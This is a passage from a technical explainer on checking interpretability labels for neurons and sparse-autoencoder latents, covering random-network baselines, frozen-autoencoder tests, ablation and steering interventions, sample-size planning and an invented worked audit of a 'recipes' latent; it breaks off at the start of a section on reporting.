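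The paper's examples show that a latent in a random network can activate on a particular word or string of letters regardless of its meaning. In an untrained network, one latent in layer 12 activated on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaching, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In another random network, a latent activated on "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Part of its label mentioned religion, which fits only the second example. A third latent activated on "lat" in a web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

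Trained networks have latents like this too, and top examples may not reveal them. One latent in the trained network was labelled as responding to economic concepts, development and business. Its three printed examples all contain the phrase "Economic Development", with most of the activation on "Development". Testing the latent on sentences about child development or software development would show whether it responds to economics or just to the word "development".

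#### Why random layers preserve structure

Suppose a list **z** records which of many properties a token has, with most entries zero, and a matrix D assigns each property a direction. The network's input is then **x** = D**z**, plus some noise. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z**, plus altered noise.

Only the directions change, not the list **z**, so an autoencoder that could find the original directions may be able to find the new ones, even if W is random. Similarly, a cipher that replaces every letter with a random symbol still has one symbol for "e", and a codebreaker can label it correctly.

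Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero, so the equation does not fully describe them. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data through small random networks. The outputs were easy to break down into a few active parts, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no such structure. Random networks may thus create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve existing sparsity, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. The noise control scored near chance, which suggests that good labels depend heavily on each token having a consistent vector.

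### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. They tested three baselines, which restrict either the decoder or the encoder, the part that decides when each latent activates:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder is trained.
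- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start random and can turn slightly, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder is trained.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, but the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

The soft-frozen baseline came from observing one autoencoder during training. After 5% of training, most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

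Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, using at most 15 top-activating passages per latent. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used each label to distinguish 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones that did not. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. For the soft-frozen one, the paper's abstract gives 0.87 and its results section gives 0.88.

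This comparison is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears, because a label describes when a latent activates, and the soft-frozen autoencoder is free to learn that timing. Its decoder directions are also not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start. The best match to that useful direction among all 73,728 random starting directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

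The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for labels because its activations depend on random directions. Only around 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which fits the low scores of Paulo and colleagues' untrained autoencoder. Some of the frozen encoder's latents still had convincing labels, such as words that express kindness. In an informal comparison on CLIP, the image-and-text network, some trained latents in two layers had clearer themes than random ones, but many in two other layers were ambiguous.

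#### Scores on other tests

Korznikov and colleagues also tested uses of latents that do not involve labels. In the probing test, a classifier uses a single latent to detect a property such as sentiment or a person's profession, and the expected score from guessing is 0.50. In the causal editing test, the researchers swap latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

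| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores of 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline achieved both. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained autoencoder did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and it explained significantly more variance in all 30. The gaps on probing are often small.

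The causal editing scores also need a lower reference point. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change where the model places Paris but would leave every other fact intact. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and frozen ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The scores were nearly equal because none of the autoencoders did much better than making no change.

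#### A test with known directions

The paper's other experiment used artificial data, so the true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They also gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at once.

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design, BatchTopK, found close matches for only three of the 3,200.

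Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that produced the data. The experiment used no labels, so it cannot show how many labels on real latents are wrong. The artificial directions were also independent of each other, unlike the properties of real text. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

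### Why some comparisons find a clear difference

Paulo and colleagues found a large gap in label scores between the trained and random cases, while Heap and colleagues found almost none in their largest model. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies randomized different things. Paulo and colleagues kept a trained network but left the autoencoder untrained, so nothing made its directions correspond to anything in the text. Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each random network, and that training could find directions that correspond to particular words. Together, the results suggest that training the autoencoder is enough to produce many high-scoring labels, even when the network is random.

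The scoring tasks also tend to give high scores to latents for single words. Suppose a latent activates on a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. If the test uses 100 random inactive passages of 32 tokens each, there is a 73% chance that the word appears in none of them. A scorer can then get a perfect result just by looking for the word. As Paulo and colleagues point out, random passages cannot show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. The scores therefore barely reflect the extra complexity of a trained network's more context-sensitive latents.

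The size of the network may also matter. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found label scores effective at separating trained from random one-layer networks, which agrees with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model. One possible explanation is the number of latents. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for each dimension of a layer, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoder had enough latents to give every token its own. But varying the number of latents between 12,288 and 98,304 on the 160-million-parameter model made little difference to the comparison, so the number of latents cannot be the whole explanation.

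A test can also use concepts that single words do not reveal. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) of networks trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, whether one piece attacks two others depends on the whole position and can't be read from any single move in the text of a game. In ordinary language, a rare word often corresponds closely to a concept, so a latent for the word can be mistaken for a latent for the concept.

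*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, several of which rely on concepts people have marked in advance. One test starts with a classifier meant to identify people's professions that has also learned to use their gender. The researchers switch off a few gender-related latents, often 20, and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on professions improves. To do well, the autoencoder has to represent the concept in a few latents and keep it separate from other concepts. This is harder than finding one latent that matches one word, although words such as "she" and "his" could still provide much of the information about gender.

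Their single-latent probing test, which Korznikov and colleagues also used, shows why the choice of baseline matters. The frozen encoder scores 0.64, which is respectable compared with guessing but no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for a classifier using the same layer's own coordinates, without an autoencoder. The fully trained autoencoder scores 0.72, a modest improvement over that classifier.

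Paulo and colleagues also compared trained latents with random directions by their effects on the network's output. They strengthened each one while the network was generating text and tested whether a short description matched the effect. Descriptions of trained latents scored higher than those of random directions, whose effects had no recognisable theme even in late layers.

### What a failed comparison means

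When labels from a random network score as well as labels from a trained one, the labels can still be true. If a latent in a random network activates on "small" and on nothing else, then "the word 'small'" accurately describes when it activates, and the label passes claims 1 and 2. But a high score doesn't show that training taught the network to represent the property.

Korznikov and colleagues list the result from random networks under the heading "spurious features". Heap and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that an autoencoder may be describing a random network faithfully, because the network does preserve the structure of its input. They also say that their results do not rule out that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks.

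A failed comparison also doesn't show that the trained network has no use for the unit, so it leaves claim 3 open. Predicting the next word requires information about the word just read, so a latent for "small" could be important in a trained language model. A random network can contain a similar latent without using it.

A label that goes beyond the word is more doubtful. If the "Christian" latent were labeled "religion", the label could score high because most sentences with the word are about religion. But the latent would also activate on Hans Christian Andersen, and not on religious texts that don't use the word. The label would be wrong whether or not the network was trained.

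Average scores can also hide differences between individual latents. In Heap and colleagues' largest model, the trained network and the random ones had similar averages, but only the trained network had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. When the averages are similar, a high score alone does not show that a latent reflects something learned, though a latent whose label holds across many different words may still reflect something learned.

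A label that beats a random network has a higher score than that kind of network can explain, but it may still name the wrong property. For example, the neuron that INVERT labelled "African chameleon" might well beat a random network, because training could have taught it to respond to Chinese text instead.

The choice of random network also affects what a comparison can show. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings and the trained network still beats it, that is evidence that the later layers added something. If the embeddings are random too, the difference could come from the embeddings alone. Networks reset to their state before training can also have much larger or smaller weights than trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, these reset networks differed more from trained ones than random networks with weights matched in size did. A researcher who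 used only reset networks could mistake an effect of weight size for something the trained network had learned.

For a single label, a researcher can often test the most likely alternative, that the unit responds to a word rather than a concept, without a random network. The test uses near misses, which should contain the word that activates the unit most, used in a sense that doesn't fit the label. If near misses activate the unit as strongly as sentences that fit the label, the label should name the word instead of the concept. If they don't, the researcher can test whether the unit also responds to the concept in sentences without the word.

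## Checking whether the network uses the neuron as labelled

Near misses can show whether a unit responds to a word or a concept, but not what the network does with the unit's activation (claim 3). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance. The label "business competition" might predict its activations well, but strengthening the latent makes the language model write about war. This could be because the latent helps the model predict "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Switching it off to stop the model from discussing business would probably suppress the wrong output.

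### How an intervention tests a label

An intervention changes the unit's activation, keeps every other activation in that layer the same, and then runs the later layers. Any change in the output must come from the change to the unit. Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average. Steering adds to the activation or subtracts from it, often pushing it far outside its usual range. An interchange replaces the activation with the same unit's activation on a different input.

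These choices affect the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing a neuron at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer imperfectly, so inserting the reconstruction changes the output even if the latent is left alone. To measure a latent's own effect, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the output from the reconstruction with the output from the same reconstruction without the latent.

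An effect on the output isn't enough to support a label, since removing almost any active unit does some harm. The harm should fall mainly on behaviour related to the label. If a unit is active only on contracts, setting it to zero can only affect contracts, so comparing the harm across kinds of text, such as contracts and medical reports, mostly tests claim 2 again. Comparing different predictions within the contracts is more informative. The table shows an invented result for the "legal terms" unit.

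| Unit set to zero | Rise in loss on legal terms | Rise in loss on other words in the same contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal terms" unit | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Average of other units equally active on these contracts | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Legal terms may be harder to predict than other words, so any damage to the network could affect them more. The second row measures this general effect. Subtracting it leaves 0.017 as the effect specific to the labelled unit.

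### Huang and colleagues' test of OpenAI's labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues used interchanges to test OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, the same labels that had predicted activations poorly. In one task, they took prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from a prompt about another country. If these neurons encode which country the prompt is about, the model should then output the other country's capital.

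They wrote two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 labels (27%) mention one of these concepts. GPT-2 XL had to complete every prompt correctly before the intervention, so its mistakes could not affect the result. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, and the score was the percentage of pairs in which the answer changed as expected.

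Huang and colleagues ranked neurons in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, by how closely each neuron's activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, and at random. They swapped the top 1% of neurons in each ranking, then larger shares up to 100%. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but still far worse than those chosen by activation.

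The ranking by activation had the advantage of using the same prompts as the test. Random neurons had no such advantage, so failing to beat them is stronger evidence against the labels. It suggests that using these labels to choose which neurons to edit would usually work no better than choosing at random.

Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons. If hundreds of neurons encode the name of a country, changing one leaves the original name in the others. A label could therefore correctly describe a neuron's small contribution and still fail this test.

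### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

Top-activating examples could still be a good guide to function if the neuron did most of its work on those inputs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the effect on each of 50,000 images. They used each neuron's average activation over the image, and defined the neuron's impact on an image as

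impact = ½ × (accuracy gained − loss added),

where the gain and the added loss come from including the neuron, and each is a share of the network's total over all images. They then sorted the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, counting helpful and harmful effects alike.

| Most strongly activating images | Share of total impact, average neuron | First layer | Last group of layers |
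|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 55% | 85% |

On average, the neuron affects each of its top 15 images eight or nine times as much as a typical image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of its total effect. MILAN, one labelling method, uses exactly 15 images per neuron.

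This way of measuring impact probably understates the top images' share. Setting a neuron to zero affects the results for every image that activates it at an ordinary level, and adding up the sizes of the changes includes many tiny ones that may be unrelated to the neuron's label. Replacing the activation with its average would barely affect the results for ordinary images. Even so, the top 15 images' share would have to be nearly 200 times as large as measured to account for half of the neuron's impact.

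A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different theme from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. Labels based on its top images cover only the snow. More than a hundred of the network's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so the neuron may well affect more predictions about dogs than about skiing.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether a label's predictions could stand in for the neuron. They replaced its real activations with those predicted from the label and calculated

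score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted activations) / (change in loss with the neuron fixed at its average),

adding up the size of the change over all images. A perfect replacement scores 1, and a label no more useful than the average scores 0. In the last group of layers, labels from *CLIP-Dissect* scored 0.02 on average. Linear Explanations, this time with up to ten concepts per neuron, scored 0.07. These scores are very low, but they don't directly test claim 3. A label that predicted every activation perfectly would score 1 whatever the network used the neuron for.

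### Whether selective neurons matter more

A neuron with one clear theme might seem more likely to be important than one that responds to many things. Morcos and colleagues' well-known evidence against this idea came from removing neurons one at a time. They first measured each neuron's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Selective neurons were no more important in ResNet-50 either.

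Later results conflict. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), describe a study in which removing single neurons gave the same result as Morcos and colleagues had found, but removing many together showed selectivity to be beneficial. They also cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing neurons selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Removing one neuron may do little harm if others carry the same information, which could explain some of the disagreement. The stage of training may matter too, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons are important in the first few passes through the training data.

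Morcos and colleagues' correlations are based on damage to the network's overall loss. A neuron could be essential for recognising crosswalks but barely affect the loss averaged over 1,000 classes, so their result doesn't refute any particular label.

### Labels written from a unit's effect on the output

Researchers can also write a label by changing a unit's activation and describing what happens to the output. Paulo and colleagues showed a language model which next tokens became more likely when they strengthened a latent, and asked it for a short label. They then had the original model continue other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the intervention. The label's intervention score is

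S = average of log p(label | text with the intervention) − average of log p(label | ordinary text),

where another language model estimates how probable the label is after reading each text. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions that changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores and fuzzing scores were slightly negatively correlated. This suggests that some latents are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. It doesn't show that labels with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects, because each latent had two labels, one for each test. Intervention scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

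Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based labels, mostly on latents from three language models. They took the input-based labels mainly from Neuronpedia and generated the output-based labels in two ways. In the first, they multiplied the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, then had GPT-4o mini write a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This method needs no input text. In the second, they strengthened the latent on 32 random passages and gave GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores rose or fell most.

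The researchers then gave each label two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a language model read three sets of generated text, one produced by strengthening the labelled latent and two by strengthening other latents. The label passed if the model matched the label to the right set, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

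Input-based labels did better on the input test, and output-based labels did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence worked better than using any one of them in most cases. On Gemma 2 2B, the combination's pass rate was 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method's.

Both tests are quite lenient. The label "animal" would easily pass the input test for a unit that responds only to pets. The output test suits labels made from promoted tokens, because strengthening the latent tends to produce those tokens. Even then, the best pass rates were about 66% for latents in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and 45% to 50% for latents of individual layers' outputs. The test also strengthens latents well beyond their usual levels, so it is better evidence about steering a model than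 about how the model normally uses the latent.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of labels for 100 latents, choosing only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of latents. For 23%, the output-based label was more general, and for another 23% the labels described complementary parts of the latent's function, such as business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. Serious disagreements may be more common among latents in general, because this sample excluded labels that failed either test.

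Some latents appear dead because nothing in the probing dataset activates them, and output-based labels can help find inputs that do. Prompts built from the tokens these latents promote activated 62% of the latents tried in the residual stream and 9% of those tried in individual layers' outputs.

### Combining both kinds of evidence

The usual scores discourage labels that describe a unit's effect, so those labels need a test that measures the effect. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked 50 labels from EleutherAI's pipeline and judged that seven described inputs when they should have described an effect on the next token. They then built an AI agent that could steer the model before writing a label. The agent rarely did so, because describing effects didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. For one latent, a human expert wrote that it anticipates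 a next word related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's label, based on input patterns, scored 85.5%.

Some 2026 studies examine from the start both when a latent activates and what happens when it is changed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) combines statistics on when each latent activates with 72 generated texts, half with the latent strengthened and half with it weakened. Each change is twice the latent's highest recorded activation, so the texts show what the latent can do under extreme changes.

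Steering at several strengths can reveal effects that a single strength would miss. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in a small Qwen model whose top examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". When they strengthened the latent, disclaimers fell from 88% of answers to 34%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Disclaimers should not have fallen if the latent simply produced them. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, so some of the change may just be damage from the steering.

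Weakening a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, as the label would predict, but the share of answers written in a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text stayed almost as varied as normal. The label was therefore partly right but incomplete.

A latent can also matter to a task without having one consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that assigned labels to arbitrary sets of words, then asked for the label of one set. Removing nine latents that were active on nearly all such prompts reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. But when they removed latents of this kind one at a time, the affected tokens varied widely from prompt to prompt. This makes sense if the latents help retrieve whatever answer the prompt specifies. A list of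 promoted tokens would be a poor label for such a latent. The label should instead name the operation, and a test should check that operation with many different answers.

### When interventions mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an interchange can produce the expected effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one direction in a layer is +1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers don't use it. A second direction is always 0, but would change the output if it moved. An interchange along either direction doesn't change the output. But swapping a French value into an English text along the diagonal between them turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which activates the second direction and changes the output. The value along the diagonal depends on the language and can affect the output, but the network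 never used it to convey the language. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction has the largest effect. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even sensible explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the examples found in real networks resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Testing the two parts of a direction separately is still a useful check, whichever side is right about the definition.

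Interventions can also miss a real function, because other units may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the Qwen model could still write recipes and repair instructions when they weakened any one of three related latents, but sometimes filled its answers with meaningless codes when they weakened all three. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard in random directions and none of 360 when they weakened other groups of three latents. However, weakening all three disturbs the network almost twice as much as weakening one by the same amount. When they weakened one latent twice as far to allow for this, codes appeared in 1 of 90 answers. The evidence that the latents compensate for one another is therefore suggestive, but based on few cases. If removing a labelled unit has no effect, a researcher should also remove the units most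 similar to it and compare the result with removing equally active groups of unrelated units.

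## Auditing one label from start to finish

An audit applies all of these checks to one label, starting with the one that takes the least work. The latent and its results in the following example are invented.

Latent 3,071 belongs to a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on a middle layer of a language model. An auditor picks it at random, before reading any of its examples. She splits three million passages of web text, each from a different document, into three sets of one million. In the first set, the 20 passages that most strongly activate the latent all come from recipes, so she labels it "recipes".

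### Writing down the claim

Before opening the second set, the auditor writes down a falsifiable claim that, on web text, the latent is active on passages from recipes and inactive on all others. She also decides that the label will pass if the confidence intervals for recall and precision both lie entirely above 0.70. The right threshold depends on how many errors the label's users can accept.

The claim also has to specify how strong an activation must be to count. The auditor counts a passage as active if the latent is above zero on any token, which is a strict choice. A higher threshold is defensible, because a network may depend little on weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a large Qwen language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They could also describe strong activations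 more precisely than weak ones. But they count roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations as strong, which is about 60,000 tokens in every million, far more than a list of twenty examples covers. A label can reasonably cover strong activations alone if its author sets the threshold before the test.

### Planning the sample size

Yan and colleagues' error margin for accuracy also applies to any other proportion measured on independent random inputs. Rearranging it gives the number of inputs needed:

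n = ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*r*²),

where *r* is the margin, *N* is the number of proportions to estimate at once, and δ is the accepted risk that at least one estimate misses by more than the margin, here 0.05.

| Proportions estimated at once | Inputs for each, within 0.10 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 740 | 4,600 |
| 8 | 290 | 1,150 | 7,200 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,100 | 13,200 |
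| 1,000,000 | 880 | 3,500 | 21,900 |

Estimating a proportion to within 0.05 takes about 740 inputs for one unit, or about 2,100 per unit for 1,000 units at once. The correction only about triples the data needed per unit because *N* appears only inside the logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times the data. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution gives smaller numbers, at most about 385 inputs for one unit and 1,650 per unit for 1,000, but it is an approximation and can fail for proportions near 0 or 1.

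Recall within 0.05 needs 740 passages that activate the unit, and precision needs 740 that fit the label.

The auditor allows for changing the label once and testing on a second dataset. With two labels, two datasets and two measures, she may have eight proportions to estimate, so she plans to use 1,200 passages for each, which gives a margin of error just under 0.05.

### The first label fails

About 1,500 passages in the second set activate the latent. The auditor draws 1,200 of them at random, so the sample covers every level of activation, and a language model judges whether each one comes from a recipe. To measure precision, the auditor has the model classify passages from the whole set in random order until it has found 1,200 from recipes. Recipes make up 1% of the set, so this takes about 120,000 passages.

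Recall is 0.93, but precision is only 0.14, so the latent is inactive on most recipe passages. On a typical detection test, with 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, "recipes" would still score about 96%.

The auditor then reads the recipe passages that did not activate the latent. Most are lists of ingredients or the cook's childhood memories. Nearly all the passages that did activate it are instructions to bake, boil or fry something for a certain number of minutes. She narrows the label to "instructions to heat food for a stated time". She used the second set to write this label, so she has to test it on the third.

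### Finding examples of a rare concept

The new label fits only about 1,600 passages in a million. A uniform random sample of 1,200 passages would contain about two of them, and finding 1,200 that fit would require reading about 750,000 random passages.

Stratified sampling avoids most of this work by dividing the inputs into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. A passage that states a cooking time almost always contains a word such as "minutes" or "hours". The auditor puts the 40,000 passages with such a word in one group and the remaining 960,000 in another. The language model reads about 30,000 passages from the smaller group to find 1,200 that fit the label.

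The larger group still needs checking, because it might contain passages that fit the label, such as one that says "simmer overnight". If the model read 3,000 passages from this group and found none that fit, up to 0.1% of the group could still fit (at 95% confidence). That would be 960 passages, more than half as many as fit in the smaller group. The auditor therefore has the model read 36,000. It finds none that fit, which lowers the limit to about 80. If it had found one, the auditor would have had to count it as about 27, since the model read only one in 27 of the group's passages. The model reads about 66,000 passages in total instead of 750,000.

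If the language model accepts even 1% of the passages that don't fit, it will add nearly 400 false examples to the smaller group's 1,600 real ones. A person or a stronger model therefore has to reread every passage it accepts.

Importance sampling does the same job without fixed groups, and works best with a rough guess at which inputs fit the label. For cases without such a guess, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) suggests sampling each input with probability roughly proportional to the squared difference between its activation and the neuron's average. In the paper's tests, this did worse than using a guess but much better than uniform sampling.

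They estimate that 90 well-chosen images with two ratings each give a correlation that is typically off by 12% to 16% of its value, so a correlation of 0.20 would be off by about 0.03. That may be accurate enough to compare labelling methods across hundreds of neurons, but judging a single label requires more accuracy. The estimate comes from five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", and vaguer labels would probably produce larger errors.

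### The second label and a second dataset

The auditor tests the new label on the third set, then on a million posts from online forums, without changing its wording. The intervals in the table account for all eight planned proportions.

| Label and data | Recall | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recipes", web text | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.98) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) | Fail |
| "Instructions to heat food for a stated time", new web text | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87) | Pass |
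| The same label, forum posts | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) | Pass |

The new label would have scored about 94% on the usual detection test, slightly below the 96% for "recipes", so anyone choosing between them by that score would have kept the wrong one.

On web text, the label fits 98% of passages in the quarter of the active sample with the strongest activations and 71% in the quarter with the weakest. On the forums, many of the misses are about heating something other than food, such as firing pottery or drying plastic for a 3D printer. "Instructions to heat something for a stated time" might therefore be a better label. But testing this third label would require fresh data, so the auditor records it as an untested alternative.

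### Random directions and an intervention

For a baseline, the auditor takes 20 random directions in the same layer and sets each one's threshold so that it is active on 1,500 passages in a million. She repeats the procedure on each direction, including one chance to revise the label. Reading takes the most work, so she uses only 200 passages to estimate each proportion and rescores the latent the same way. Each unit's score is the lower of its recall and precision. The latent scores 0.80 and the best random direction scores 0.22. The p-value is 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 directions, so the gap between the scores is more informative.

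None of this shows what the network does with the latent. Recipes often follow a cooking time with a description of the finished food, such as "until golden". If the network uses the latent to predict these descriptions, setting it to zero should raise the loss on those words more than on other words in the same passages. The auditor writes down this prediction before testing it on 400 new passages. The loss rises by 0.041 on the descriptions and by 0.006 on other words. Setting other, equally active latents to zero raises the loss by an average of 0.009 on the descriptions and 0.005 on other words. The effect specific to this latent is (0.041 − 0.006) − (0.009 − 0.005) = 0.031, with a bootstrap interval of 0.022 to 0.040.

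An intervention can miss a real effect if it uses the wrong text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from its interpretability team, describes two units whose top examples both concern the colour green. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first unit changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the second had no effect on that answer, but it did change the answer to a question about the hexadecimal code for green. The second unit seems to handle colours written as code, which its top examples had not made clear.

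The team also collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units in each group by how likely they were to have the effect. When Claude saw only top-activating examples, the right unit's average rank was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Adding information about the later units each unit influences improved this to 0.381. The task was hard by design because the team chose units that looked alike, but an auditor often has to choose among similar candidates too.

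### What to do when a check fails

Any change of wording creates a new label, which needs testing on new data.

| Failed check | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh top-activating examples do not fit | The original theme was a coincidence | Drop the label |
| Low precision | The label is too broad | Narrow it |
| Low recall, and the misses resemble the examples that fit | The label is too narrow | Widen it |
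| Low recall, and the misses have a theme of their own | The unit responds to two things | Split it into two labels and test both |
| Low recall only for weak activations | The label describes strong activations | Narrow the claim to activations above a stated level |
| Near misses that contain the same word activate the unit | The unit responds to the word, whatever it means | Replace the concept with the word |
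| A second dataset gives low scores | The label depends on the kind of text | Narrow the claim to the first kind, or look for a wider label that fits both |
| The interval includes the pass mark | There is too little data to decide | Keep the wording and collect more inputs |
| Random directions score as well | Any direction in the layer would get an equally good label | Keep the description, but drop the claim that the unit is special |
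| No similar latent appears with another seed | The autoencoder could have divided the activations differently | Keep the label for this latent, but drop the claim that the network has a separate unit for the property |
| An intervention has no effect | The network may not use the unit, other units may compensate, or the text may be unsuitable | Try other text and related units, then drop the claim about use |
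| An intervention has an unexpected effect | The unit's inputs and its effect have different themes | Split it into an input label and an output label |

The last row applies to a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). The neuron contributes the word "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of its activating inputs does not mention "John". Widening that description to cover software and scripture would not help much, but a label for the neuron's output could be the single word "John".

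### What to report

Readers can judge a label only if they know how its author arrived at it. For the invented latent, a short report would include:

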